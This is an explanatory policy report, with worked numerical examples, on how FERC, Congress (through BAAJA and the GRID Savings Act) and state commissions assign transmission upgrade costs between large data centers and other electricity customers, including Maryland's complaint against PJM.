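But the 1994 policy allows a utility to charge the higher amount and does not require it. Meyer and colleagues found that utilities seldom choose the incremental rate, so customers usually share the cost of an expensive upgrade, as in the first row of the table. A utility has little reason to choose the incremental rate, because it collects the same total either way and the average rate avoids disputes over which customer made an upgrade necessary.

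FERC has also made exceptions, in some cases letting regional grid operators combine the two charges on the grounds that an independent operator has no power plants of its own to favor. In 1998 it told the Midwest's operator that the ban did not apply to regional proposals, but it rejected that operator's plan because the owners of the lines would have avoided the charge. Grid Strategies' *Federal Transmission Pricing Vol 1* notes that current FERC commissioners have repeatedly cited the policy when writing about large new customers.

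### Peskoe's case for charging both

Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard Law School, argued in Utility Dive in 2026 that the ban should not protect data centers. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. FERC wrote the 1994 policy to stop utilities from overcharging rival power producers for the use of their lines. Data centers are not a utility's rivals. They are its customers.
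2. The policy bans two charges for the same facilities. It does not ban different charges for different facilities.
3. A data center needs two sets of facilities: the whole existing network, and the upgrades that the utility builds to serve it.
4. A utility that charges embedded cost for the network and incremental cost for the upgrades is therefore charging for each facility once.

Peskoe concludes that FERC should read its policy this way, or amend it if it can't, and then find that any transmission rate charging a data center less than both costs is unjust and unreasonable. That finding would make the rate illegal under the Federal Power Act.

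The claim about different facilities has good support in the policy itself. In a footnote to the ban, FERC invited utilities to propose embedded cost for some lines and incremental cost for others. Peskoe also points to contracts that FERC approved in 2014 for a wind farm. The utility divided the farm's request into three blocks and charged the embedded rate for the block its existing lines could carry, and the higher of embedded and incremental cost for the blocks that needed upgrades.

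Utilities could treat data centers the same way without any change in policy. Suppose the network in the example has room for 200 of the 500 MW, and the $96 million upgrade is for the other 300. The data center would pay about $20 million for the first 200 MW and $96 million for the rest, for a total of $116 million. Everyone else would pay $980 million. Peskoe thinks the data center would still be paying too little, because a wind farm sends its power along a particular path, while a data center draws on the entire network for every megawatt it uses.

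This would be the double charge that FERC banned if the utility left the upgrades in everyone's average rate and also billed the data center for them. The utility would then collect $1,192 million for a network that costs $1,096 million. Taking the upgrades out of the average, as in the example above, prevents this. Meyer and colleagues include the same safeguard in their version of the idea, though they warn that separating the costs would need care.

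A stronger version of the objection, which bookkeeping doesn't resolve, is that the data center would pay more than it adds to the utility's costs. It is buying one service, the delivery of 500 MW, which adds $96 million to those costs. If it pays $144 million, the other customers end up $48 million better off than if it had never come, which looks rather like a subsidy. FERC said in 1994 that new transmission customers should not subsidize existing ones.

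It looks less like a subsidy when the data center is compared with an ordinary new customer. A 500 MW factory that needed no upgrades would pay the same $48 million toward the existing network and save everyone else the same amount, which isn't usually called a subsidy. If the data center paid only for its upgrades, it would be the only customer using the existing lines for free, and its upgrades would be useless without those lines. Peskoe and the New Jersey utility seem to be right on this point.

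The yearly cost of an upgrade falls as the equipment ages, while the average rate tends to rise as the utility replaces old lines at today's prices. If the data center's charge under averaging started at $52 million and grew by 3 percent a year, it would overtake the falling cost of the upgrades after about 13 years. From then on, a data center charged only the incremental cost would pay less than an ordinary customer of the same size. Meyer and colleagues cite a study by the consultancy Concentric Energy Advisors that found the same pattern for a hypothetical 200 MW customer, even in total payments since the start. One remedy they mention is to start with the incremental rate and switch to the embedded (average) rate once the embedded rate is higher.

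Peskoe's argument is weaker on who benefits from the upgrades. A new high-voltage line usually makes the network more reliable for other customers too, and courts have held that people who benefit from a line should help pay for it. If other customers received a quarter of the benefit of the $96 million upgrade, they would owe $24 million of its cost. The data center would pay about $120 million and the other customers $976 million. The other customers would still be better off, but by half as much as under Peskoe's full charge.

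FERC's transmission charges usually fall on the utility that serves a data center, not on the data center itself. Data centers don't compete with utilities, but the utility serving one may be a city or a rural cooperative that depends on the lines of a larger company competing for the same customer. If the larger company could charge both costs to the cooperative but not to itself, it could easily win the data center's business. FERC worried about a similar abuse in 1994. Applying the same charge to every utility that serves a large data center, including the owner of the lines, would prevent most of this abuse.

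A change at FERC alone would not be enough either, because the state commission would still decide how to split the $144 million between the data center and households.

### Maryland's complaint against PJM

In March 2026, before Peskoe wrote, data center developers signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, agreeing to pay for all the new power delivery equipment their projects required. The pledge has no enforcement mechanism, according to Latitude Media, though its signatories grew from seven to 200 companies and governors. Peskoe accused utilities of thwarting the pledge by including billions of dollars of upgrades in the rates that everyone pays.

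Customers in one state can also pay for transmission that serves data centers in another. On May 7, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), a state agency that represents household utility customers, filed a complaint with FERC against PJM, the regional grid operator. The office said Marylanders would pay about $1.6 billion over ten years for transmission projects that PJM had approved mainly to serve data centers in other states, especially Virginia.

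PJM divides its region into zones and splits the cost of major projects among them by two methods. One follows each zone's share of total demand. The other uses a computer model to estimate how much each zone uses the new line. The office's figures cover three rounds of planning:

| PJM planning round | Total investment | Maryland's share | Added to Maryland bills over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
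| 2022, window 3 | $5.1 billion | $628 million | $561 million |
| 2024, window 1 | $5.3 billion | $533 million | $550 million |
| 2025, window 1 | $11.8 billion | $839 million | $510 million |
| Total | $22.3 billion | $2.0 billion | $1.6 billion |

Maryland's share of the price of the equipment is $2.0 billion. Customers would pay $1.6 billion toward it in the first ten years and more later. The ten-year average is about $160 million a year, shared among households and businesses in a state of roughly six million people.

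About two-thirds of Maryland's $2.0 billion comes from the computer model, the method that is supposed to follow actual use. The office argues that PJM applies the model wrongly and uses speculative demand forecasts in it. A study the office commissioned projects that Maryland could become responsible for another $5.4 billion of projects built between 2031 and 2035, compared with $7.1 billion over the previous 20 years.

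These numbers come from an advocate, and it is hard to show how much of the construction data centers caused. Meyer and colleagues report that PJM's independent market monitor linked $1.4 billion of the 2022 round's $5.1 billion, just over a quarter, to "Data Center Alley" in Northern Virginia. The monitor was counting upgrades for one cluster, so its figure doesn't disprove the office's broader claim, but it suggests that the share attributed to data centers depends heavily on which upgrades are counted.

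The office asked FERC to make PJM restudy the three rounds, refund zones that had paid for other zones' data centers, and assign such costs in future to the zones where the data centers are. In the long run, it wants data centers to pay up front for all their network upgrades and also pay for their continuing use of the network. That sounds like Peskoe's proposal, but the office would allow credits where appropriate. If a data center gets all its money back through credits, it has lent the utility the cost of the upgrade, and other customers still share that cost.

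Maryland can't solve this through its own retail rates, because the data centers are in other states. Even if Virginia's regulators made data centers there pay all of Virginia's share of transmission costs, Maryland's share would stay the same.

Maryland lawmakers backed the complaint in June (Howland 2026, *Maryland lawmakers back data center transmission cost complaint at FERC*). No ruling had been reported by early December, so the case appears to be still pending.

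### FERC's June orders

FERC's commissioners voted unanimously for the June 18 "show cause" orders, which told the regional grid operators to defend their rules or change them. Latitude Media reported that the commissioners agreed the rules had fallen behind the demands of data centers but declined to take over a process that states had traditionally run. Writing a national rule would probably have taken much longer than issuing the orders.

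*Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) described the operators as on a "short leash." Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act: "I say this not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

For PJM, though, the order seems to have missed the question Maryland had raised six weeks earlier. On July 17, consumer advocates from five states told FERC that it had failed to address who pays for network upgrades (Howland 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). If they are right, this is a serious gap, because PJM could connect data centers faster under better rules and still charge Maryland for part of the cost.

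The operators filed their proposed changes by mid-November, after FERC rejected most of a separate PJM plan for large customers in October. PJM proposed to study requests from large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators focused on flexible demand, customers who bring their own power supply, and making costs more transparent. Transparency would help state regulators, who often can't tell which transmission costs come from data centers, but it wouldn't by itself shift any costs. As of early December, there were no reports that FERC had ruled on the filings.

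### The GRID Savings Act

Senator Heinrich introduced the GRID Savings Act on August 3, while the operators were still working on their answers. It would have made FERC write the national rules that the commissioners had just declined to write. It would have applied to customers above 150 MW that wanted to connect to the interstate transmission system, which left out most of Texas because the state's main grid is largely separate from the rest of the country's.

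Heinrich presented the bill as a matter of equal treatment. For two decades, a company connecting a new power plant has had to go through a detailed study, pay for the upgrades it needs to connect safely, and put up money to show it is serious. The bill would have applied the same basic approach to very large electricity users.

In the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich Introduces Legislation to Ensure Large Users of Electricity Pay* (2026), Heinrich said his bill would require large customers to pay for "the facilities needed to connect them to the grid." Paying for upgrades to the backbone of the transmission network would be optional, and companies that did so would receive transmission service in return. Latitude Media described this incentive as a quicker connection.

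Under that distinction, the 500 MW data center in the example would have had to pay for the $96 million upgrade if FERC had decided that the connection needed it. If FERC had treated the upgrade as part of the backbone, the company could have declined to pay, and the other customers might have kept paying their $44 million. Congress never had to settle the point in this bill, because BAAJA, which had its own charge for large data centers, overtook it the following month.

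## What covered data centers must now pay for transmission

BAAJA seems to have removed the choice that Senator Heinrich's August bill gave companies over whether to pay for backbone upgrades. As introduced in September, it required data centers to pay "all of their associated transmission costs," according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Heinrich Outlines How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver Cheaper Energy* (2026). If the final law kept that requirement, the data center in the 500 MW example has to pay for its $96 million upgrade whether FERC treats the upgrade as part of the connection or part of the backbone.

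The requirement was in Section 2107 of the bill a week before the Senate vote, when *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability* (Kircher and Cha, 2026) criticized it. Senators were still circulating amendments after that, so the section number and wording may differ in the law Trump signed.

### Whether data centers also pay for the old lines

A data center could owe the incremental cost of its own upgrades, the higher of that and the embedded cost of the network, or both costs together ("and" pricing). The committee's fact sheet, Grid Strategies' announcement of its analysis and the news reports describe the charge but give no formula. Most of the descriptions are more consistent with "and" pricing, but only the statute can settle which method applies.

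Edwards reported that regulators would make large data centers pay for their electricity and for the upgrades needed to serve them. An ordinary electricity bill already includes a share of the existing network's cost, so this seems to mean that data centers would pay for the upgrades in addition to that share. Goggin and colleagues called the bill "a major shift in the current paradigm" for transmission pricing. That would be a strong phrase for a "higher of" rule, which FERC has allowed utilities to use since 1994, though few do.

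The estimate that data centers would pay $55 billion instead of $20 billion is also consistent with charging both costs. The ratio is nearly the same as in the example, where charging both raises the data center's bill from $52 million to $144 million. But this is weak evidence, because a "higher of" rule would give the same ratio if the upgrade cost about $150 million a year instead of $96 million.

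EconoTimes describes the signed law less precisely, saying that data centers pay whatever costs regulators assign to them. FERC could fit that description with a "higher of" rule or a formula of its own. "And" pricing is still the more likely reading, but it isn't certain without the statute's text.

The table shows how much each reading would change the data center's yearly charge, compared with averaging all costs. Other customers' charges would change by the same amount in the opposite direction.

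| Reading of the law | Site needing a $96 million upgrade | Site needing a $24 million upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades only | $44 million more | $25 million less |
| Higher of the two costs | $44 million more | No change |
| Both costs | $92 million more | $23 million more |

A rule that charged only for upgrades would give a discount to every data center whose site needs few of them, and households would pay for it. Congress is very unlikely to have wanted that. The choice between the other two readings, "and" pricing and "higher of" pricing, matters most to companies whose sites need little new equipment. Under "and" pricing, they would still pay almost 50% more than they do under averaging, so they have the strongest reason to push for a "higher of" rule at FERC.

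### Who sends the bill, and who receives it

FERC usually sets what one utility pays another, so it isn't obvious that the new charge would go to data centers themselves.

In states that let customers buy power from one company and delivery from another, FERC already regulates the transmission charge, even when the final customer pays it. Elsewhere, a utility sells power and delivery together, and FERC has left the whole retail price to the state commission. The Supreme Court accepted that division in *New York v. FERC* in 2002. BAAJA could override it for large data centers by putting the federal charge directly on their bills. It could also keep the division and have FERC charge the utility that serves the data center, leaving the state commission to decide who finally pays.

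The difference could be serious for a small utility. Suppose a rural cooperative with 300 MW of existing customers signs up the 500 MW data center, and FERC charges the cooperative under "and" pricing. Its transmission bill is about $172 million a year, with $144 million due to the data center and $29 million to everyone else (figures are rounded). If the cooperative passes the $144 million on to the data center, its other members, whom Congress wrote the rule to protect, pay the $29 million. If it spreads the whole bill evenly over 800 MW, they pay about $65 million, more than twice as much.

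A wholesale charge also makes little sense when one company both owns the lines and serves the data center, because the company would be billing itself. FERC would need some way to keep the charge separate in the company's accounts, or other customers could not check that the data center had paid it.

It is also unclear whether the rule applies to every utility. FERC's ordinary power over transmission rates mostly covers investor-owned companies. It doesn't cover city-owned utilities, most rural cooperatives, most of the Texas grid, or federal agencies such as the Tennessee Valley Authority. The Federal Power Act calls the companies under FERC's rate authority "public utilities," even though publicly owned utilities aren't included. The Act's term "electric utility" is much broader and includes government agencies that sell power.

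Goggin and colleagues wrote "electric utilities," but they may have used the term in its everyday sense. If the statute uses the term "public utility," a developer could avoid the federal charge by building in the Tennessee Valley or in a city that owns its power company.

The charge covers only electricity. Kircher and Cha point out that gas utilities could still spread the cost of extending pipelines to data centers among all their customers, and that data centers' demand could raise the wholesale price of gas for everyone. A campus that builds its own gas plant to avoid the transmission charge might move some of the cost from its neighbors' electricity bills to their gas bills. This is a fair criticism of the law's scope, but it doesn't affect whether the electricity charge works.

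### Deciding which upgrades a data center caused

FERC could adapt its rules for new power plants, whose developers pay for network upgrades that would not be needed "but for" their plants. But outside the regions with grid operators, the utility normally repays the developer over time through credits on transmission bills. FERC has let regional grid operators omit these refunds.

Copying the refunds would turn a data center's payment into a loan, which is hard to square with "all of their associated transmission costs."

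The "but for" test fails when several data centers apply together. Suppose an existing line can carry another 160 MW, and three data centers want to connect nearby. Power takes many paths through a network, so only part of each site's supply would flow over this line: 60 MW for the 100 MW site, 30 MW for the 150 MW site and 90 MW for the 250 MW site. The line could carry the flow for any two of the sites, but all three would put 180 MW on it, and the utility would have to build an upgrade costing $30 million a year.

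Without any one of the three, the utility wouldn't need the upgrade. The test therefore makes each data center responsible for the full $30 million, which would bring in $90 million for a $30 million upgrade. FERC needs another rule to divide the cost, and the obvious candidates give very different results:

| How to divide $30 million a year | 100 MW site | 150 MW site | 250 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|
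| Last to apply pays (here, the 150 MW site) | $0 | $30 million | $0 |
| By size | $6 million | $9 million | $15 million |
| By power added to the overloaded line | $10 million | $5 million | $15 million |

Charging the last applicant is easy to administer but produces absurd results. The 150 MW site adds the least load to the line yet pays for all of it. Companies would also rush to file early requests for sites they might never build. In a 2023 rule on power plants, FERC told utilities to study applicants in groups and divide the cost of most network upgrades according to each project's effect on the equipment. The same method, shown in the last row of the table, would suit data centers and give companies some reason to choose sites that put less strain on the line.

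PJM's plan to study large customers and power plants together, which Howland reported in November, would make the division even harder. A 500 MW gas plant next to a 500 MW data center might remove the need for an upgrade. But if the plant's developer later dropped out, the upgrade would be necessary again, and the data center could reasonably say that it had chosen the site because of the plant. A rule that protects other customers would have to put that risk on the data center, at least until the plant's developer had made a binding commitment to build.

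### An upgrade the utility had already planned

Suppose the utility in the 500 MW example announced its $96 million upgrade in 2025, for completion in 2033, and the data center applied in 2027. Under a strict "but for" test, the data center didn't cause the upgrade, so the utility would put the cost in everyone's average rate.

If the data center needs the upgrade by 2027 and the utility had planned it for 2033, the data center has caused the utility to build six years early. It could fairly pay the upgrade's full cost for those six years, with other customers starting to share the cost in 2033. The yearly cost falls slowly, and the six years total about $554 million. This approach would work only if FERC trusted the utility's original date. A developer would want the utility to say it had always planned to build soon, and a utility eager for a large new customer might agree.

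Forecasts are a bigger problem. Utilities and grid operators plan large lines by predicting how much power a region will use in ten years, and data centers have recently accounted for much of the growth in some regions. A planner may approve a line because of expected demand from data centers before any particular one has applied. When a company does apply, it can truthfully say that the line was already in the plan.

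Maryland's complaint against PJM is about such lines. A BAAJA rule based only on individual applications would not change who pays most of those costs.

FERC could instead have planners run their forecasts twice, once with large data centers and once without. Upgrades needed only in the forecast with data centers would count as data center costs, and every covered data center in the area would pay a share as it connected. If fewer data centers connected than expected, their payments would not cover the lines the utility had already built.

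The fact sheet's word "associated" is broad enough to allow this approach but doesn't clearly require it. BAAJA at least forces the commission to address who pays for network upgrades, a question consumer advocates accused the commission of leaving out in July.

### An upgrade that also relieves congestion

Congestion occurs when lines are too full to carry the cheapest available power, so the grid operator has to use a more expensive plant closer to customers. A new line for a data center can reduce congestion, which benefits other customers, so it seems fair for them to pay for that benefit.

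Choosing what to compare is the hard part. Suppose congestion costs the other customers $40 million a year today. If the data center connected without an upgrade, that cost would rise to $120 million. With both the data center and the upgrade, it would be $16 million.

Compared with today, the upgrade leaves other customers $24 million a year better off, a quarter of its $96 million cost. That is the same share as in the earlier discussion of Peskoe's proposal, and the result under "and" pricing is also the same, with the data center paying $120 million and everyone else $976 million. The data center's lawyers would prefer to compare other customers' congestion costs without the upgrade, $120 million a year, with their costs after it, $16 million. They could then argue that the upgrade saves other customers $104 million a year, more than its whole cost, so those customers should pay for all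 of it. But most of that supposed saving comes from preventing congestion that the data center would have caused.

Other customers are still better off, because they paid $1,000 million before the data center arrived and have also saved $24 million on congestion. If FERC accepted the wrong comparison and included the whole upgrade's cost in their share, they would pay $1,048 million, slightly more than under plain averaging.

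All these congestion figures come from computer models that depend on guesses about fuel prices, new power plants and how hard the data center will run. For every ten percentage points of the upgrade's cost that FERC assigns to other customers, they pay $9.6 million more a year. A fixed share, or a rule that the data center pays everything unless it can prove a benefit to others, would be less accurate in some cases but would cost much less to argue about. EconoTimes reports that the law "limits" cost shifting. If that wording closely reflects the statute, Congress may have left room for some sharing.

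### Paying up front or over the years

The example's $96 million a year pays for about $800 million of equipment. A data center could instead give the utility the $800 million before construction. The utility would then earn no return on the upgrade, because it would have none of its own money invested. The data center would owe about $16 million a year for taxes and upkeep, plus its $48 million share of the old network.

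Other customers would be safer if data centers paid up front, since a company that leaves after five years would already have paid. Utilities may like this less, because they would lose that return. The smallest covered data centers could struggle to raise the money, while a company spending billions of dollars on an AI campus probably wouldn't.

BAAJA seems to impose a continuing charge. Earthjustice, in the analysis that Johnson quotes, described it as "new transmission rates designed to account for their full costs," and customers normally pay rates monthly. That doesn't rule out deposits or payments during construction.

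A continuing charge needs to be secured by cash, a bank's letter of credit or a guarantee from a financially strong parent company. Under straight-line depreciation, $700 million of the $800 million would still be unpaid after five years. FERC already requires deposits and security from power plant developers, and could use those requirements as a model. Goggin and colleagues mention neither a payment schedule nor security in announcing their analysis. If the statute doesn't include security terms either, FERC could set them in its rule or leave them to utilities and state commissions.

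### Paying less for interruptible power

Some data centers could avoid much of the charge by accepting the non-firm service that EconoTimes reported. Suppose the network can fully supply the 500 MW data center for most of the year but has only 200 MW to spare in the busiest hours. The data center could buy 200 MW of guaranteed service and agree to lose the other 300 MW when the network is short of capacity.

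The utility wouldn't need the upgrade. Instead of $144 million, the data center would pay about $20 million for the guaranteed part, plus whatever FERC allowed for the rest. The data center would need batteries, its own generators or computing jobs that could wait. Training an AI model can often pause for a few hours, but a hospital's records system has to keep running.

Other customers would pay about $980 million, minus any revenue from the non-firm part. That is less than the $1,000 million they paid before the data center came, but more than the $952 million they would pay if it bought guaranteed service at the full "and" price. But nobody has to build $800 million of equipment in the hope that the data center stays for decades.

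In October, FERC objected to a compulsory version of this idea, PJM's plan to cut power to large customers that hadn't brought matching new generation. FERC found that the plan intruded on state authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). A voluntary discount that Congress has approved should be easier to defend legally. State rules may still matter, because the local utility will often be the one that has to switch the data center off.

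### How the money reaches other customers

Utilities already have a way to credit the extra money to other customers. Many recalculate their transmission rates every year with a FERC-approved formula, and they subtract certain kinds of income from the revenue requirement before dividing it among customers.

In the 500 MW example, the utility would subtract the data center's $144 million before setting everyone else's rate. A local utility with 2,000 MW of demand would pay roughly $18 million a year less than under averaging.

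Some utilities charge a fixed rate until they or FERC reopen it, instead of using a yearly formula. These utilities could keep the extra money in the meantime. FERC could prevent this by requiring every covered utility to pass the money on each year.

The lower cost would first benefit the companies that buy transmission service: local utilities, cooperatives, city power departments and the line owner's own retail business. Households would benefit later, after a state commission has dealt with it. Edwards wrote that states could use the revenue to cut existing customers' rates, while Goggin and colleagues assigned that job to utilities, but they may have been describing different stages of this process.

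The order of the credits matters when several areas share the cost of a line. Suppose a neighboring zone pays $24 million of the $96 million upgrade and the data center's own zone pays $72 million. If the data center's $96 million goes entirely to its own zone, customers there gain $24 million and the neighbors are still out $24 million. The sensible order is to repay everyone paying for the upgrade in proportion to their share, then use the remaining $48 million to reduce the cost of the older lines. Without a rule like this, BAAJA could cut bills in Virginia but leave Maryland's complaint unresolved.

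### What has to happen before any bill changes

FERC's proposed rule is due around March 3, 2027, if EconoTimes is right about the 90-day deadline. A proposal doesn't change anyone's rate. FERC must take public comments, answer the important ones and issue a final rule. Utilities and regional operators then file new rates, which FERC reviews one by one.

FERC's 2023 rule on connecting power plants took 13 months from proposal to final version, and utilities had until the following April to file their plans. Its 2024 rule on long-term transmission planning took 25 months. At those speeds, FERC would finish the data center rule between April 2028 and April 2029, and transmission charges would be unlikely to fall before 2029. Congress may have set deadlines that would shorten the later steps. FERC could also move faster because the rule covers one type of customer and FERC staff have been studying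 large customers since late 2025.

The regional operators wrote their November filings before Congress passed BAAJA, so FERC has to decide whether to approve them now and order changes later or hold them until the new rule is ready. Approving them now would let data centers connect sooner, but possibly on terms that FERC would have to rewrite within two years.

Existing contracts could delay the change for some sites. Most transmission customers buy service under standard terms that the utility can change with FERC's approval, so they have no right to keep today's price. But when two companies have negotiated a fixed price, FERC normally presumes that it is fair and overrides it only if it would seriously harm the public. Congress can set that presumption aside in a statute. How much data centers with signed contracts pay could depend on whether it did so in this law.

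A data center may also have a fixed-price retail contract with its local utility. If FERC raises the utility's transmission bill and the contract doesn't let the utility pass the increase on, the utility will probably ask the state to let it charge its other customers instead. A single clause passing on changes in federal charges can prevent this in new contracts, and utilities negotiating with data centers this winter should include one.

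### FERC's other new work

FERC hadn't published a schedule for the rule by December 5, two days after the signing, as far as public reports show. McCarthy (2026) writes in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?* that the main question for the commission is how to prioritize its new workload.

The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources described new federal duties on planning lines within and between regions, equipment that gets more capacity out of existing lines, and automated systems for connecting power plants. Wholesale markets would have to admit small local generators and virtual power plants, which are groups of home batteries and similar devices that a company controls together. FERC would also get more authority to approve major interstate lines, so it would have more applications to judge.

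FERC's cost specialists will have to work on both the data center charge and BAAJA's separate rules for sharing the cost of lines between regions. Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, called the rules for these lines "by far probably the most important part of this bill" in an interview with DiGangi for *BAAJA gives federal regulators ‘bigger hammer’ to break transmission blocks* (2026). The charge and the rules also overlap, since a line between regions may carry power to data centers at one end.

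The 90-day deadline should keep the data center rule among FERC's top priorities, but it could also lead to a proposal with little detail. FERC could meet the deadline by publishing a broad outline in March and asking the public how to divide the cost of shared upgrades or measure benefits. That would leave most of the hard decisions to the final rule.

### Likely challenges in court

Opponents generally can't sue until FERC has issued a final rule. They then have 30 days to ask the commission to reconsider, which they must do before going to a federal appeals court. The rule stays in force during the case unless FERC or the court suspends it.

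States may object that FERC is setting retail prices. BAAJA gives FERC a much stronger legal basis than it had in June, because only Congress can extend FERC's authority. The dispute will be over how far Congress extended it. In 2016 the Supreme Court upheld a FERC rule that affected retail customers, because the rule itself governed wholesale markets. A charge on the utility would fit easily within that decision, but a charge directly on a data center's retail bill would need clearer support in BAAJA's text.

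Data center companies are more likely to challenge the amount they are charged. Courts have required transmission charges to roughly match the benefits a customer receives or the costs it causes. In 2009 a federal appeals court in Chicago rejected FERC's decision to spread the cost of PJM's largest new lines across the whole region, because the commission hadn't shown that utilities in the Midwest would benefit enough from lines in the East. A data center could use the same reasoning against a rule that charged it the full cost of an upgrade that clearly helped its neighbors too. This is a good reason for FERC to allow some cost sharing, even if consumer advocates would rather it didn't.

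Companies might also argue that "and" pricing violates the 1994 policy. If the statute requires both charges, that argument fails, because an agency's policy can't override an act of Congress. If the statute only tells FERC to assign data centers their costs, FERC will have to explain why it changed its policy, and it would probably rely mainly on Peskoe's point about different facilities.

A long case could make utilities cautious about passing on the savings. The dispute over PJM's lines began with a FERC decision in 2007, went back to the appeals court in 2014, and ended in 2018 with a settlement that adjusted years of past charges. If FERC lost a similar case over "and" pricing after two years of charges, as much as $184 million could be in dispute for the 500 MW data center alone. Utilities might have to recover some of that from the customers whose charges they had reduced.

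## What the states decide

Even if a federal charge survives every appeal, it determines only what a utility owes for transmission. The state commission decides how much of that the utility collects from households, and it usually approves the cost of the local wires too. For the household in the first example, transmission was $21.46 of a $145.92 monthly bill, so the household would still pay $124.46 if FERC made transmission free.

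BAAJA's main provision for the rest of the bill seems to be the Ratepayer Protection Floor, a set of further customer protections that states can adopt. Published accounts conflict on whether states have to act on it.

### How a commission divides the bill

A commission can divide transmission costs among households, businesses and factories by each group's share of demand in the busiest hours, or by its share of the electricity used over the year. The local utility that saved $18 million a year under the federal charge was left with a transmission bill of about $190 million. If its households account for 55 percent of demand at the peak but only 40 percent of yearly use, they pay about $105 million by the first method and $76 million by the second. The commission's choice changes the households' share by $29 million, which is more than the federal charge saved all the utility's customers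 combined.

Data centers run day and night, so their share of yearly electricity use is larger than their share of peak demand. They therefore pay less when a state divides grid costs by peak demand rather than yearly use. They have a fair argument for this method, since utilities build lines for the busiest hours.

A commission also has to decide how many kilowatt-hours to divide the costs by. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, accuses some utilities of combining updated costs with old, lower sales figures, which locks in a higher rate. Suppose the invented utility from the first example spends $150 million a year on transmission and distribution and sells 2 billion kWh, so delivery costs 7.5 cents per kWh. A data center then adds 175 million kWh of sales and $6 million of costs. Dividing the new total of $156 million by the new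 sales gives about 7.2 cents per kWh, and the household saves $2.81 a month. Dividing it by the old sales gives 7.8 cents, so the household pays $2.58 a month more than before the data center, and the utility collects almost $14 million a year above its costs until the next rate case.

Utilities have reason to be wary of sales forecasts, because a data center may open late or never. But a commission can deal with that by correcting the rate each year for actual sales, instead of leaving the data center out of the forecast.

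States differ in how much control they have over the cost of generating power. Virginia's commission reviews the power plants that the state's largest utility, Dominion, builds and charges to customers. Ohio and Maryland opened their retail markets to competing suppliers, so the price of power there depends largely on PJM's wholesale markets, which FERC regulates. Commissions in those two states can protect households from the cost of a badly planned substation much more easily than from the cost of an expensive power plant.

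### FERC's October ruling on PJM

On October 9, 2026, FERC showed how far it thinks federal power extends by rejecting most of PJM's plan for connecting large customers. The rejected parts included an interim form of service and rules called "bring your own new capacity," Howland reported.

In the June order that told PJM to defend its existing rules, FERC (2026) had described "a host of urgent challenges" in serving large customers while keeping the grid reliable and affordable. But it found that PJM's plan to cut power to large customers that lacked matching new generation intruded on state jurisdiction.

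Data centers usually buy their power at retail, and the Federal Power Act leaves retail sales to the states, along with most decisions about power plants. In an emergency, PJM can tell a utility to reduce demand by 500 MW, and the utility then chooses which customers to cut under rules that its state oversees. A PJM rule requiring utilities to cut particular retail customers first would have made part of that choice for the state, which is probably why FERC thought the plan intruded on state authority. FERC also thought the plan might be discriminatory, so it might have failed even with the states' consent.

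The June orders asked grid operators how large customers connect to the transmission network, pay for upgrades and pay for transmission service, according to White & Case. BAAJA's transmission charge is well within those topics. A rule requiring a data center to build a power plant or sign a 12-year retail contract would fall outside them, unless Congress changed the boundary between federal and state authority.

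Energy Secretary Chris Wright's description of the law suggests that Congress made a major change. Wright said that anyone developing a data center would have "to develop power to supply it," bring capital up front and make sure that electricity prices in the surrounding community did not rise, according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). The article itself describes a narrower requirement, that data centers pay for their own grid connections. Neither Goggin and colleagues nor EconoTimes mentions a duty to develop power. Such a duty would be among the law's most important provisions, so its absence from their accounts is a good reason to doubt that Wright was describing a binding rule.

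### What the Ratepayer Protection Floor contains

Goggin and colleagues, writing about the September bill, described the floor as additional policies that "could be implemented by states," which sounds optional. EconoTimes described the signed law's retail protections in much firmer terms, reporting that utilities must obtain money or guarantees before they build and that households cannot be assigned added retail costs. EconoTimes doesn't use the floor's name, but these protections are probably part of the floor because they concern retail customers and utility contracts.

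The table shows what each protection would do on each reading.

| Protection, as EconoTimes reports it | If it binds utilities everywhere | If it is optional and a state does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The data center's operator provides a financial guarantee or other funding before the utility builds or upgrades anything for it | The utility can't start work without the money or guarantee | The utility can build on the strength of a forecast, if existing state rules let it |
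| The operator may still owe grid costs after it ends its contract or stops buying power | The utility can pursue the operator for what it still owes | The contract and any state tariff decide what the operator owes |
| Other customers pay no added retail costs tied to the data center | The commission can't approve a rate that includes those costs | The commission divides costs as it did before |

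Congress could also have required states to consider the protections without requiring them to adopt any. A commission would then have to examine and rule on each one, but it could reject them all.

Under the Constitution, Congress can regulate utilities itself and override conflicting state rules, but it can't order a state to write regulations. The Supreme Court said so in *New York v. United States* in 1992 and again in *Murphy v. NCAA* in 2018. If Congress wanted these protections to apply everywhere, the safe way was to put the duty on utilities or data centers, because a provision telling each state to adopt a tariff would be easy to challenge in court.

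Both accounts may be right. A model policy for states usually contains firm language because its drafters expect it to bind utilities once a state adopts it. The floor could require guarantees from every data center in a participating state and still leave each state free to stay out. The Senate may also have made the floor stricter between September and the final vote. The optional reading seems somewhat more likely, mainly because Goggin and colleagues specialize in these rules, while EconoTimes covered them in three short paragraphs. A clear instruction to utilities in the signed statute would show that the floor is mandatory.

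Senator Whitehouse, one of the bill's sponsors, said in a statement quoted by ABC News that the bill would make "current and future data centers" pay for upgrades without passing any costs to consumers. If the floor is optional, that would be true of retail costs only in states that chose to apply it. If the floor is mandatory, a state commission would still have to decide which costs are "tied to" a data center, and it would face the same disputes as FERC over lines that several customers need.

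### Reporting sales to data centers

The fact sheet from Senator Heinrich's side also described a requirement for utilities to report their sales to data centers separately. Commissions could use those figures to see how much of a rise in electricity sales comes from data centers. Federal sales statistics don't show this, because they sort customers into residential, commercial, industrial and transportation, and most data centers fall into the commercial group with offices and shops. A rise in that group's total could come from more computing or from a hot summer.

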